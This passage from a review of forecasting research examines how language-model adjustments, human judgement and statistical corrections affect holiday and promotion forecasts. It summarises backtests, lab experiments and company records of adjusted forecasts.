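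Versions with parts of the procedure removed did worse on the same shops, and whether the language model's adjustments helped or hurt depended on the cases it learned from. When the model chose labels but had no stored cases, the error was 1,386, higher than the unadjusted baseline. When it stored only those of its own past adjustments that had improved the forecast, without searching for better ones, the error was 1,632, or 24% above the baseline.

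Kwon and colleagues also examined three tasks in which giving Chronos-2 the outside variables directly did not improve its forecasts. Two of them use daily retail series with event information, one of orders at seven warehouses of the online grocer Rohlik and the other of Walmart's sales by item from the M5 forecasting competition.

| Series | Mean absolute error, past counts alone | With variables fed to Chronos-2 | With JudgeCast's adjustments |
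|---|---|---|---|
| Rohlik orders | 546 | 586 | 524 |
| M5 item sales | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.01 |

Adding the variables, which cover prices, store operations and weather along with events, raised the error by 7% for Rohlik and 4% for M5. Event information can therefore harm a forecast made with ordinary retail data, but these percentages don't show how often it does, because the researchers selected tasks where this happened. JudgeCast's adjustments lowered the error by 4% for Rohlik but by only 0.6% for M5. The study gives no separate score for holidays.

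Sometimes direct input is much better than adjustment. For Nordic electricity prices, feeding the load and wind forecasts to Chronos-2 cut the mean squared error from 25.1 to 15.9, while adjustment with JudgeCast reached 19.7. When the researchers shifted the load forecast by 12 hours, so that it no longer matched the prices, the error with direct input rose to 25.0, almost erasing the gain, but JudgeCast's error rose only to 21.5. A holiday regressor on the wrong date is a similar mistake, though the study did not test one.

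The backtests on the seven main datasets may also leak information. Their test periods end between 2015 and 2019, years before the language model, GPT-5 mini, came out, so the model may have learned facts about those periods in training. Other methods that used the same model did much worse than JudgeCast, which suggests that remembered facts do not explain most of JudgeCast's gain. Trip.com's agent is less exposed to this problem because its tests cover 2026 and use the company's own data.

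### How the adjustments fail

Kwon and colleagues looked at JudgeCast's failures on electricity prices in the US market PJM and found three main types.

Some adjustments went in the wrong direction. This tended to happen when the outside variables were only slightly unusual and similar past cases had effects of mixed sign. Adjusting for small festival effects carries the same risk.

Other adjustments were unnecessary because the baseline was already close to the outcome. Past cases supported adjusting, and nothing available at the time showed that these cases would differ. A forecaster with a year-over-year baseline can better judge whether to adjust, because the calendar shows whether the comparison week already contains the festival.

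In the third failure, the baseline needed a correction that changed sign partway through the forecast period, but the adjustment kept the same sign. Applying a single percentage to a whole holiday window causes the same error when a count rises before the holiday and falls during it.

In the five electricity-price series, the best of five candidate adjustments, chosen with the outcome known, failed to beat the unadjusted baseline in 6% to 15% of the training cases. The system stores only the cases in which an adjustment helped, so it never retrieves an example of leaving the whole forecast unchanged. This may encourage unnecessary changes.

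### From hourly load to weekly counts

These trials differ from a weekly count forecast mainly in their baseline. In the Karlsruhe trial, the models received 49 weeks of history, so for most annual holidays they never saw the same holiday a year earlier. The trial compared a forecast that lacked the event with one that included it. A year-over-year baseline for Thanksgiving week already includes Thanksgiving, and none of these trials tested an extra adjustment on top of such a baseline. The results apply best to a moving holiday that falls in the target week but not in the comparison week.

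Weekly totals dilute a holiday's effect, and with it the gain from modelling the holiday. Suppose a forecast misses an ordinary day by about 3% of a day's count, independently from day to day, and misses a holiday it doesn't account for by 30%. The holiday error is ten times the ordinary daily error. In the weekly total, the holiday adds an error of 4.3% (30% ÷ 7), against an ordinary weekly error of 1.1% (3% ÷ √7), so the ratio falls to about four. If the daily errors all run in the same direction, they don't average out, and the ratio is only 1.4. Gains of 50% or 80% on the holidays themselves will therefore be smaller for the weeks that contain them.

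The most successful encoding, which treats a holiday as a Sunday, can't be applied directly to weekly counts, because no ordinary week resembles a week with a Monday holiday. But a forecaster who has daily counts can use it and add up the days. For example, a clinic that sees 200 patients on each weekday, 100 on Saturday and 40 on Sunday sees 1,140 a week. Treating a Monday holiday as a Sunday gives 980, which is 14% lower, before any allowance for patients who come later in the week instead. The encoding is unsuitable for days that raise a count, such as Black Friday in a shoe shop.

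The short horizon matters less for the holiday effect than for the rest of the forecast, because a holiday's date is as certain a year ahead as a day ahead. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, forecast the load of 24 European countries from weeks to a year ahead, which covers the usual range for weekly counts. Their model estimates each holiday's effect separately, lets the effect of fixed-date holidays vary with the weekday, and marks 18 December to 6 January as a holiday period. It was more accurate than ten common benchmark models and than the same model without temperature, holiday and autoregressive effects, which carry recent errors forward. The rest of the forecast error grows with the horizon, however, so the gain from holiday information becomes a smaller share of the total.

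The losses on ordinary days arose because the added variables changed the forecast for every day of the year. They should be easier to avoid in weekly work. A forecaster who multiplies the baseline by an event effect changes the forecast only for weeks that contain the event or whose comparator week contained it.

Such a trial is also harder to run with weekly data. The Karlsruhe test year contains roughly 110 holiday forecasts across the nine series, while a single weekly series with five years of data contains only five weeks with a given festival. If an adjustment were worthless and equally likely to do better or worse than the baseline each year, it would still beat the baseline in at least four of the five years 19% of the time.

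## Experiments in which people adjust a forecast for an event

Laboratory experiments avoid the shortage of events that limits a backtest on weekly counts. The researchers invent the series, so they know the true effect of every event and can show each participant dozens of them. Participants usually see a chart of past sales with the promotions marked, often with a statistical forecast, and predict the next period or two. Nearly all of these experiments are about sales promotions, which only partly resemble holidays.

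Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, asked people to forecast series in which special events sometimes disturbed the regular pattern. They varied the complexity of the pattern, the amount of noise, how noticeable and how predictive the information about the event was, and whether participants saw a statistical forecast. The statistical forecast helped under some conditions, but people changed it when it was highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been an ideal baseline for adding the event's effect.

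### Too low for the event, too high without it

De Baets (2016), in *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting*, measured the effect of these mistakes. In her first experiment, 153 students at University College London each saw 40 sales series of 50 periods. Ordinary sales averaged 300 units, with noise of 7%. Promotions took place in either 5 or 20 of the 50 periods and raised sales by 10% to 40%, depending on their size, which the chart showed as a bar. The students forecast sales for the next two periods, one of which had a promotion.

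One group had no statistical forecast. A second saw a baseline made from sales with the promotion effects removed. A third saw a cruder forecast made from the raw sales, with those effects left in. The table gives the mean absolute error in units for the first two groups and for the baseline alone. These errors exclude the unpredictable noise in the outcome.

| Promotions in the past data | Period to forecast | Baseline alone | Students with the baseline | Students without a forecast |
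|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 periods | Promotion | 76 | 30 | 33 |
| 20 of 50 periods | Ordinary | 4 | 29 | 35 |
| 5 of 50 periods | Promotion | 77 | 31 | 35 |
| 5 of 50 periods | Ordinary | 8 | 24 | 30 |

The students' adjustments cut the baseline's error by more than half in promotion periods. In ordinary periods, where the baseline needed no change, they made the error three to seven times as large. Whether the adjustments reduce the average error depends on how common promotions are. If promotions make up 10% of periods, the average error is about 15 units for the baseline alone and 25 for the students' forecasts. Using the students' forecasts only in promotion periods would reduce it to 10.

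In all three groups, the students' forecasts were too low on average for promotion periods, by 4 to 11 units, and too high for ordinary periods, by 8 to 18 units. Having a statistical forecast reduced the absolute error by about 14%, because the students' forecasts became less scattered, but it did not remove this bias. The crude forecast helped as much as the baseline.

De Baets attributes the bias to anchoring. In her account, people first estimate the average of the whole series, promotions included, then adjust up for a promotion or down for an ordinary period, but not far enough. This fits the finding that forecasts for ordinary periods were further off when the past data contained more promotions, since these raise the average.

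Anchoring on the average cannot fully explain the overshooting. With 5 promotions in 50 periods, the average is only about 7.5 units above ordinary sales, but students without a statistical forecast overshot ordinary periods by nearly 13 units. De Baets suggests that students who had the baseline could see it was plainly wrong for promotions, and may have stopped trusting it for ordinary periods too.

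### When the forecast already includes the event

The second experiment tested this idea with another 50 students, who saw a statistical forecast that already included the correct effect of each promotion and were told so. The bias almost disappeared, with average errors between 2.8 units too low and 2.5 units too high. *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018), the published version, reports that random error fell by about a fifth. The absolute error was 23 units, compared with 29 for the students who had seen the baseline. The two groups did otherwise the same task but in separate experiments, so some of the difference could come from the students.

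The students adjusted even this near-perfect forecast. Their error in ordinary periods was 20 to 23 units, whereas accepting the forecast unchanged would have given an error of 4 to 8. De Baets compares this to a 1995 experiment by Gardner and Berry, in which people controlling a system could ask for perfectly correct advice. They asked for it 44% of the time and followed it in 73% of those cases, so they followed it about a third of the time overall.

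When a forecast already includes the effect of an event, people may add the effect again. In *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023) tested students who had taken a forecasting course. Each student forecast a promotion period for 12 products, with a chart of 36 past periods that included four earlier promotions. The screen showed either a baseline forecast or one from a model that included promotion effects, and the students knew which. According to Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), students shown the second kind often misread the information, adjusted too much and lost accuracy. Some of this is probably double counting, because the model already contained the uplift and the screen also gave the average uplift (50%) and reasons to expect a good promotion.

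Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, had people adjust Prophet's forecasts of daily food sales at Walmart. One forecast, for Memorial Day 2016, was 70 units. The model started from a general level of 72, subtracted 28 for the time of year and 17 because the day was a Monday, then added 43 for Memorial Day. Because the result is so close to the general level, the model appears to have ignored the holiday. Someone who knew that the holiday raises sales by 43 units could easily add them again and forecast 113.

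About 230 people took part online, most of them recruited for their experience of management or sales. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three products and could earn a bonus for improving on them. One group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw its components, such as the weekly pattern and the event effects. A third group could also redraw the level and the seasonal patterns.

| What participants saw | Forecasts they changed | Size of changes, as a share of the model's total error | Final error relative to Prophet |
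|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 38% | 1.07 |
| Forecast and components | 78% | 25% | 1.05 |
| Components they could redraw | 62% | 32% | 1.08 |

All three groups made the forecasts worse, by 5% to 8% on average, and their final errors did not differ significantly. People who were shown the components made fewer and smaller changes. People who could redraw the components made even fewer changes, but they also made four of the five largest, because moving one line can alter the whole forecast.

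Feddersen calls his design a worst case, since participants knew nothing that the model did not, and the bonus rewarded improvements but did not penalize mistakes. Participants were better at correcting obviously bad forecasts than at leaving good ones alone. On average, their adjustments helped for products where Prophet had been less accurate than simple exponential smoothing, a basic method that averages recent values. For one of these products, the forecast was visibly too low on the chart, and participants raised it.

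### The latest event and other distractions

In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019) studied how much people add to a baseline forecast that excludes a promotion. They gave management students in Britain and Turkey a baseline for each of 12 products, a chart with one past promotion, and the information that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. The screen also showed up to four reasons why the next promotion might do better or worse than usual, such as a large budget or a failed attempt to sign a celebrity. These reasons had no effect on the simulated sales, so the best forecast was always about 50% above the baseline.

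The median adjustment among the 112 students in the analysis was only 30%. On a baseline of 200 units, that gives a forecast of 260 when the expected figure was 300. This is still much more accurate than making no adjustment, and any increase smaller than twice the true effect would also be an improvement. Offering a reward for accuracy made no significant difference.

The students based their forecasts partly on the last promotion. When its sales were 10% higher relative to the baseline, their forecasts were about 3% higher. The last promotion did not help predict the next, because each promotion's effect was independent of the one before. The true effect varied only between 40% and 60% of the baseline, while the noise in a single period had a standard deviation of 20% or 40% of the baseline, so most of the apparent difference between strong and weak promotions was chance. Fildes and colleagues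 think that students placed their forecast between the baseline and the last promotion's sales, which would explain why it was usually too low.

Students also added up the good and bad reasons, and their forecasts were about 10% lower with four bad reasons than with four good ones. In a second experiment, 30 executives on a business course saw either a past promotion or a set of reasons, and both moved their forecasts away from the 50%. Their median adjustment was about 40%. The last promotion affected the executives' forecasts more than the students', at about 7% for every 10%, though the executives who saw it had no reasons to distract them.

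These participants may have felt that typing 50% every time was too simple to be what the researchers wanted. Fildes and colleagues accept this, but argue that forecasters at work feel a similar pressure to show that they have done something. Sroginis and colleagues found the same reliance on the last uplift when the chart showed four past promotions instead of one. Their participants also largely ignored information about why earlier promotions had succeeded or failed, but tended to react to over-optimistic statements about the next promotion.

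Goodwin and Fildes had found an exception in 1999. When a series was very noisy, earlier promotions had no influence on people's forecasts, apparently because their effects were lost among the other ups and downs. Ignoring the last event was close to correct in that case, since it deserved little weight. Forecasters of holiday weeks are therefore more at risk of giving last year's festival too much weight when the series is fairly smooth, because the festival stands out on the chart even though chance accounts for part of its height.

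People also see patterns in random variation. In a 1993 experiment by O'Connor and colleagues, which Feddersen reviews, business and doctoral students forecast artificial series whose level sometimes changed. The students responded to the changes more slowly than exponential smoothing did, and in the meantime they tried to extrapolate random movements. A forecaster could mistake an ordinary week that came in 3% high for the start of a trend.

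Feddersen describes an experiment in which Goodwin and colleagues (2011) gave people rumours about the direction of a coming change. The rumours were right 62.5% of the time, and people persistently acted on them. Suppose sales move by m in the rumoured direction when the rumour is right, and by m in the other direction when it is wrong. The expected change is then 0.625m − 0.375m = 0.25m, so the best adjustment is a quarter of the rumoured effect. Adjusting by the full m gives an expected squared error of 0.375 × (2m)² = 1.5m², which is 50% more than the m² from ignoring the rumour.

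In a 1998 experiment by Remus and colleagues, described in Feddersen's review, business students made good use of correct rumours and quickly recognised incorrect ones. Information that is right only somewhat more often than wrong is harder to use, and much of what a forecaster hears about an upcoming festival is probably of that kind.

### Stock targets that leak into the forecast

In companies, forecasts are more often too high than too low, the opposite of the students' error. One reason may be that forecasters think about the cost of running out of stock. Fahimnia and colleagues tested this in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* with 368 people in Australia and the Netherlands, most with forecasting experience. Participants saw 30 weeks of sales and made four forecasts for week 31, two with a promotion and two without. The researchers told them to forecast only the most likely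 sales and paid them for accuracy.

Some participants also learned the retailer's service level, the target probability of not running out of stock. This should affect how much a shop orders, but it does not affect how much customers will buy. The table gives the average bias in the forecasts for a drink with a shelf life of nine months and for bread with a shelf life of one day.

| Target shown | Drink, ordinary week | Drink, promotion | Bread, ordinary week | Bread, promotion |
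|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% | +5.1% | +5.9% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% | +2.0% | −5.4% |

Compared with showing no target, the 98.5% target raised forecasts by 4 to 6 percentage points in ordinary weeks and by 8 to 11 in promotion weeks. The 85% target, which people in this industry regard as low, had no significant effect overall. The results did not support Fahimnia and colleagues' expectation that people would be more cautious with bread because unsold loaves go to waste.

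A hospital manager who must not run short of beds at Christmas, or an airport manager who fears long queues at Thanksgiving, could make the same mistake of building a safety margin into the forecast. They can avoid this by forecasting the likely count and adding the margin only when deciding on staff or stock. Otherwise someone who uses the forecast later may add a second margin, and any estimate of the holiday effect from the adjusted forecasts will be too high.

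### Aids that reduced the errors

Several experiments looked for ways to keep the useful adjustments and prevent the others. In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), Goodwin tried three changes to the procedure:

- The statistical forecast stood unless the participant explicitly asked to change it.
- The participant had to record a reason for any change.
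- The participant entered the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast.

The first two improved accuracy, and the third had less effect. According to Feddersen's review, the first two reduced harmful adjustments while leaving the beneficial ones in place. A little extra effort probably discourages people from making changes for no particular reason, but not changes they believe in. Both are easy to copy in a spreadsheet by putting a column for the reason next to the column for the adjustment.

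In the 2011 experiment with rumours, Goodwin and colleagues compared two kinds of software, one that guided people's adjustments and one that restricted them. Guidance encouraged necessary adjustments and discouraged unnecessary ones, but too much restriction could lead to larger and more harmful changes.

Other aids help people choose the size of an adjustment once one is needed. Lee, Goodwin and colleagues (2007) tested a system that found past promotions similar to the next one and showed their average effect. According to Fildes and colleagues, it made people's forecasts more accurate. People may find the average of a few similar cases more convincing than a general average, which would reconcile this result with the experiment in which students knew the average uplift and drifted away from it. No experiment here compared the two kinds of average directly. For a holiday, an equivalent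 aid would show the effect in each of the past three or four years along with their mean, so that people don't see last year's figure alone.

A third approach splits the judgement into parts. In a second experiment in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021), software broke the written information about a promotion into pieces that people assessed one at a time. They made fewer and smaller adjustments and forecast more accurately, whether they started from a baseline forecast or one that included promotions. Feddersen's participants also worked with separate parts, but those who could redraw them did no better. This may be because Sroginis's participants were assessing new information that the model lacked, while Feddersen's could reshape the weekly and yearly patterns, which the model had already estimated from far more data than a person can take in from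 a chart.

Evidence conflicts on whether showing people the outcomes of earlier forecasts builds trust in a good baseline. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets report that people predicting from a set of indicators prefer the algorithm's forecasts until they see the outcomes, and then prefer human ones. Experiments with time series have found the reverse.

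### How far sales promotions resemble holidays

Promotions and holidays are both events whose dates a forecaster knows in advance, and both briefly disturb a count. De Baets and Harvey (2023), in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, classify such events by their properties and by the kind of impact they have. Promotions and holidays differ in both respects.

The most important difference between promotions and holidays is in the baseline. A company chooses when to run a promotion, so the comparator week often has none and the forecaster has to add the effect. A holiday recurs on a public calendar, so last year's comparator week may already contain it. The students who added 30% when they should have added 50% are therefore a fair model of someone forecasting the week that Easter has moved into. For Thanksgiving week with an aligned baseline, where the right adjustment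 is usually zero, the better comparison is with the people who saw a forecast that already included the event, and who did best when they changed it least.

Annual holidays also give people fewer past events to learn from. De Baets's students saw 5 or 20 promotions in 50 periods, whereas a weekly series has one Easter in about 52 weeks. Fildes and colleagues showed a single past promotion on their charts, which is closer to what someone sees on a chart of the past year, and their participants' adjustments were clearly pulled towards the last event.

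The simulated promotions could only raise sales, while many holidays lower a count. If people anchor on the average, they should forecast too high for a holiday week when a clinic is quiet, and too low for the weeks around it. These experiments did not test that prediction. De Baets's promotions also affected only a single period, so her students never had to allow for customers who buy earlier or later than usual. For events like Black Friday, which is both a promotion and a calendar date, companies often have experts adjust the forecast for demand before and after the event as well as for the uplift, according to Lancaster University's *Black Friday, Cyber Monday and Christmas sales*.

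Wishful thinking may affect holiday forecasts less than promotion forecasts. A promotion usually has a sponsor inside the company who hopes it will succeed, and the over-optimistic statements that Sroginis and colleagues wrote for their participants imitate that optimism. Nobody in a benefits office has a stake in a large Thanksgiving effect, though the fear of running short can also push a forecast up.

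Feddersen's experiment most resembles holiday forecasting, because it used real sales, a real calendar and a model that had already estimated the event effects. He scored each 14-day forecast as a whole, so the results cannot show whether people's adjustments reduced accuracy more on the event days or on the ordinary days around them.

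## What company records show about adjusted forecasts

Many companies record the baseline (which they usually call the system forecast), the final forecast after any adjustment, and the outcome for each product and period. These records can be used to calculate forecast value added, the gain or loss in accuracy from the adjustment. Suppose a clinic's baseline is 1,000 patients and the manager raises it to 1,100. If 1,080 patients come, the error falls from 80 to 20 and the value added is 60 patients. If 1,010 come, the error rises from 10 to 90 and the value added is −80.

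Forecasters at work may know things that students in an experiment cannot, such as what a large customer plans to order. But pressure from colleagues, bosses and targets can move their forecasts away from the most likely outcome.

### Four companies

The best-known study is by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, and adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. The working paper behind the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives these details:

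| Company | Forecasts for each | Forecasts | Products | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Month | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food | Month | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | Month | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer | Week | 55,740 | 783 | About 10% |

Only the retailer forecast weekly. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they had no time to change most of them. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month.

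The next table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) before and after the adjustments, leaving out the most extreme 2% of errors. The three manufacturers are combined because their results were similar. The last two columns show how often the forecasters adjusted the baseline in the right direction. An adjustment is small if it is below the company's median for adjustments in that direction.

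| Adjusted forecasts | Number | MAPE of baseline | MAPE after adjustment | Right direction, small changes | Right direction, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 77% | 82% |

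Across all adjusted forecasts, the manufacturers' MAPE fell by 3.6 percentage points and the retailer's rose by about 13. If the manufacturers had kept their downward changes and cancelled every upward one, their MAPE would have fallen by 9.3 points.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the success of large changes to the courage needed to make them. A forecaster who gets a large change wrong may have to explain it to senior managers, so most large changes are based on reliable information. Small changes are often tweaks or hedges. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, before people get tired.

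Small adjustments mainly waste time. They do limited harm, because an adjustment can't change the error by more than its own size. Fildes and colleagues used held-back data from later periods to test a rule that cancelled the smaller half of all adjustments, and it did not improve accuracy. For forecasts the retailer had lowered, the rule raised the MAPE from 23.6% to 27.0%, because most of the small downward changes had been right.

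Upward changes did worse mostly because of optimism. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the baseline was typically about 10% below the outcome and the final forecast was about 9% above it. The typical change was therefore roughly twice the size needed, and an adjustment that large no longer reduces the error. Forecasters who expect a promotion to work hear the same hope from colleagues in sales and marketing, but they probably get no such encouragement when they expect sales to fall.

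At the manufacturers, 43% of the upward changes that followed a wrong-way change were also in the wrong direction. That share should have been small if the earlier changes had been right but early, with the extra sales arriving a month later than expected.

The retailer's figures have another cause. Fildes and Goodwin learned that its staff were often estimating how much stock would make running out unlikely. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to cover all but extreme demand, and still call the result a forecast. Where staff raised the forecast, the baseline's typical error was zero, and the final forecasts were typically 39% too high. Stock targets influenced forecasts in the same way in an experiment by Fahimnia and colleagues. The retailer's results are the only weekly ones in the study, and they are little evidence of how well people can predict a weekly count when they are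 trying to.

The baselines were also weak. At the retailer, repeating the latest known value was more accurate than either the system's forecast or the adjusted one. Some companies fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of data because they believed older patterns no longer applied. Six months can't include last year's Christmas, so the forecasters had to add any holiday effect themselves. Some of the value they added would have disappeared with a better baseline.

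### How the error measure changes the result

Percentage errors make upward changes look worse than they are. Suppose a forecaster twice raises a baseline of 100 to 150, and the outcomes are 50 and 200. The change adds 50 units to the first error and removes 50 from the second, so the mean absolute error stays at 75. But the percentage errors go from 100% and 50% to 200% and 25%, which raises the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 75% to 112.5%. Downward changes look better than they are. If the forecaster twice lowers 100 to 50 and the outcomes are 50 and 150, the mean absolute error is again unchanged, but the MAPE falls from 67% to 33%.

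Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, re-examined the household-products company using a longer run of data that included 4,779 adjusted monthly forecasts. Their measure, the average relative MAE, divides the mean absolute error of each product's adjusted forecasts by that of its baseline forecasts. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. A value below 1 means the adjustments helped.

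| Adjusted forecasts | MAPE of baseline | MAPE after adjustment | Average relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 38.9% | 61.5% | 0.96 |
| Lowered | 70.5% | 45.1% | 0.71 |
| All | 47.9% | 56.9% | 0.90 |

The adjustments made the forecasts clearly worse as measured by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), but reduced the error by 10% as measured by average relative mean absolute error (MAE). Even the upward adjustments helped slightly on the second measure.

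The geometric mean matters because ordinary averages of error ratios favour the baseline. If adjustments halve the error for one product and double it for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the adjustments look harmful, but their geometric mean is 1, meaning no overall change. MASE has the same weakness when researchers average it over many series.

The average relative MAE is the better guide here, because an error of 50 units usually does the same damage whether sales were high or low. It weakens the case against upward changes but doesn't remove it, since they cut the error by 4%, compared with 29% for downward changes. Upward changes also went the wrong way more often, a comparison that doesn't depend on any error measure. The distortion should be smaller for most weekly counts of travellers or patients, which rarely fall to half their expected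 level.

### Gains for about half of the products

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using one method. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, though results differed between datasets. As in the four-company study, upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly when they were large.

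If the baseline is roughly unbiased, adjustments unrelated to the outcome only add noise, so they should improve accuracy for fewer than half of the products. The forecasters improved it for just over half, so they knew something, but not much. The researchers found only weak evidence that the forecasters made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, or to cues with little predictive value.

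In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) give a large error in the previous forecast as one reason people adjust forecasts. Someone whose forecast for an ordinary week was 6% too low may be tempted to add 6% to the next one, but this helps only if the cause of the error is still present.

### Correcting the bias

When forecasters regularly adjust too far, their error is predictable, and the 2025 reanalysis found that removing it improved the adjusted forecasts. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) describes a correction of this kind that anyone with past records can calculate.

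Suppose a chain has records of four upward adjustments at two shops. Over all past weeks, the baseline forecast has been off by an average of 50 units at shop A and 200 units at shop B.

| Shop | Baseline | Adjusted forecast | Outcome | Adjustment ÷ average miss | Remaining error ÷ average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 600 | 540 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| A | 500 | 550 | 530 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,600 | 2,320 | 3.0 | −1.4 |
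| B | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,100 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The remaining error is the outcome minus the adjusted forecast, so a negative number means that the forecast was too high. The correction has four steps:

1. Divide each adjustment and each remaining error by the shop's average miss, as in the last two columns, so that large and small shops can share one calculation.
2. Fit a line through zero that predicts the remaining error from the adjustment. Its slope is the sum of the products of the two columns divided by the sum of the squared adjustments, here −7.5 ÷ 15 = −0.5.
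3. Apply the line to a new adjustment. If the forecaster raises shop A's baseline from 500 to 580, the scaled adjustment is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6, and the predicted error is −0.8.
4. Convert the prediction back to units and add it to the forecast. That gives −0.8 × 50 = −40, and the corrected forecast is 540.

A slope of −0.5 means keeping half of each adjustment. This is a form of shrinkage in which the share kept comes from the forecasters' own record rather than a prior. Davydenko and colleagues fitted curves instead of a straight line, and treated upward and downward adjustments separately.

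The correction was tested at a consumer-goods company with 413 products, using about 80% of the data for fitting and the rest for scoring. On a measure nearly the same as the average relative MAE, the adjusted forecasts had an average error about 7% below the baseline's before the correction and about 16% below it afterward, so roughly a tenth of the error in the adjusted forecasts had been predictable.

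### Averaging the baseline and the adjusted forecast

A simpler method, which needs no past records, is to average the baseline and the adjusted forecast. Blattberg and Hoch proposed this in 1990 as "50% model, 50% manager". They had in mind a manager who forecasts independently of the model, so that the two forecasts often miss on opposite sides and their errors partly cancel.

When a manager starts from the baseline, the result is not an independent forecast, and averaging it with the baseline halves the manager's adjustment. This still protects against overshooting. An adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast if it is less than twice the true effect, so a halved adjustment helps if the original was less than four times that effect. But halving makes an adjustment of the right size too small, and an adjustment in the wrong direction still makes the forecast worse.

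The working paper on the four companies tested both methods on held-back data. Its correction was a regression that predicts the outcome from the baseline and the adjustment, with separate coefficients for upward and downward adjustments. The table shows the MAPE for the retailer's weekly forecasts.

| Retailer's forecasts | Baseline | Adjusted | Average of the two | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
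| Raised (627) | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Lowered (612) | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Averaging improved the forecasts the retailer had raised but worsened those it had lowered, because the downward changes were already about right. The regression did better in both cases, though part of its gain may come from rescaling a poor baseline. At the manufacturers, the regression cut the MAPE of the raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9%, about the same as the unadjusted baseline's 32.3%. It made little difference to the lowered forecasts.

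Averaging is therefore a reasonable default for upward changes when there are no records, and a correction is better once records exist. Both depend on people continuing to adjust forecasts as they did before. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters who know a formula will alter their numbers may put in less effort or exaggerate to cancel it out.

A correction based on one kind of adjustment can also be wrong for another. Suppose only half of the increase that forecasters add for promotions usually materialises. A correction based on those promotions would also halve a well-founded increase for an Easter that has moved into the target week, and the forecast would be too low. Holiday adjustments need their own correction, or none until there are enough past ones to estimate it.

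Newer methods use human judgement as an input while the algorithm learns. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested one that repeatedly reweights human judgement and model predictions. This method was more accurate than plain adjustment, statistical correction or averaging. They conclude that the benefit of judgement depends on how the company combines it with the model.

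### Adjustments for promotions

Most company records don't show why a forecaster changed a number, but some mark weeks with promotions, which are one reason for a change. *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) uses such records. It analyses 18,096 weekly forecasts for 169 products of a household-goods manufacturer from October 2008 to July 2011, of which 1,515 were for weeks with a promotion.

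The baseline came from exponential smoothing, which can't account for an upcoming promotion, and in promotion weeks it was typically 30% below the outcome. The managers knew about the promotions and changed all but 85 of these forecasts, but their final forecasts were typically 16% above the outcome. For an outcome of 100 units, the baseline would be about 70 and the final forecast about 116, an increase of 46 units when 30 were needed. That adjustment would still reduce the error from 30 units to 16, because it is less than twice the increase needed.

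A few enormous changes made the average worse. Upward adjustments in promotion weeks reduced the error when they were smaller than about three standard deviations of the product's sales. Larger ones increased it, and some were nearly ten standard deviations. Beyond some size, increases are more likely to reflect enthusiasm than information. The four-company study found that large changes help more than small ones, but it counted any change above the median as large.

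These managers raised their forecasts too much, while students in the promotion experiments typically raised theirs too little. The students had no sales team to please or shelves to keep full, which probably explains much of the difference.

Trapero and colleagues also built a simple statistical alternative that adds a promotion effect, estimated from past promotions, to exponential smoothing. The table gives the mean absolute error on held-back data, in standard deviations of each product's sales.

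| Weeks | Baseline | Managers' forecast | Model with promotion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a promotion | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Without a promotion | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In promotion weeks, the managers' forecasts were less accurate than the unadjusted baseline, and the model's forecasts were more accurate than both. The ranking is the same if percentage errors are replaced with a relative measure like the one Davydenko and Fildes recommend. On that measure, the managers' error was 14% higher than the baseline's and the model's was 7% lower.

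The managers still had information that was missing from the model. A weighted combination of the model's and managers' forecasts, with different weights for very large changes, had the lowest error. This suggests using a regressor to estimate the usual effect of an event and asking people only about what is different this time. For a festival, that might be a road closure or a new competitor.

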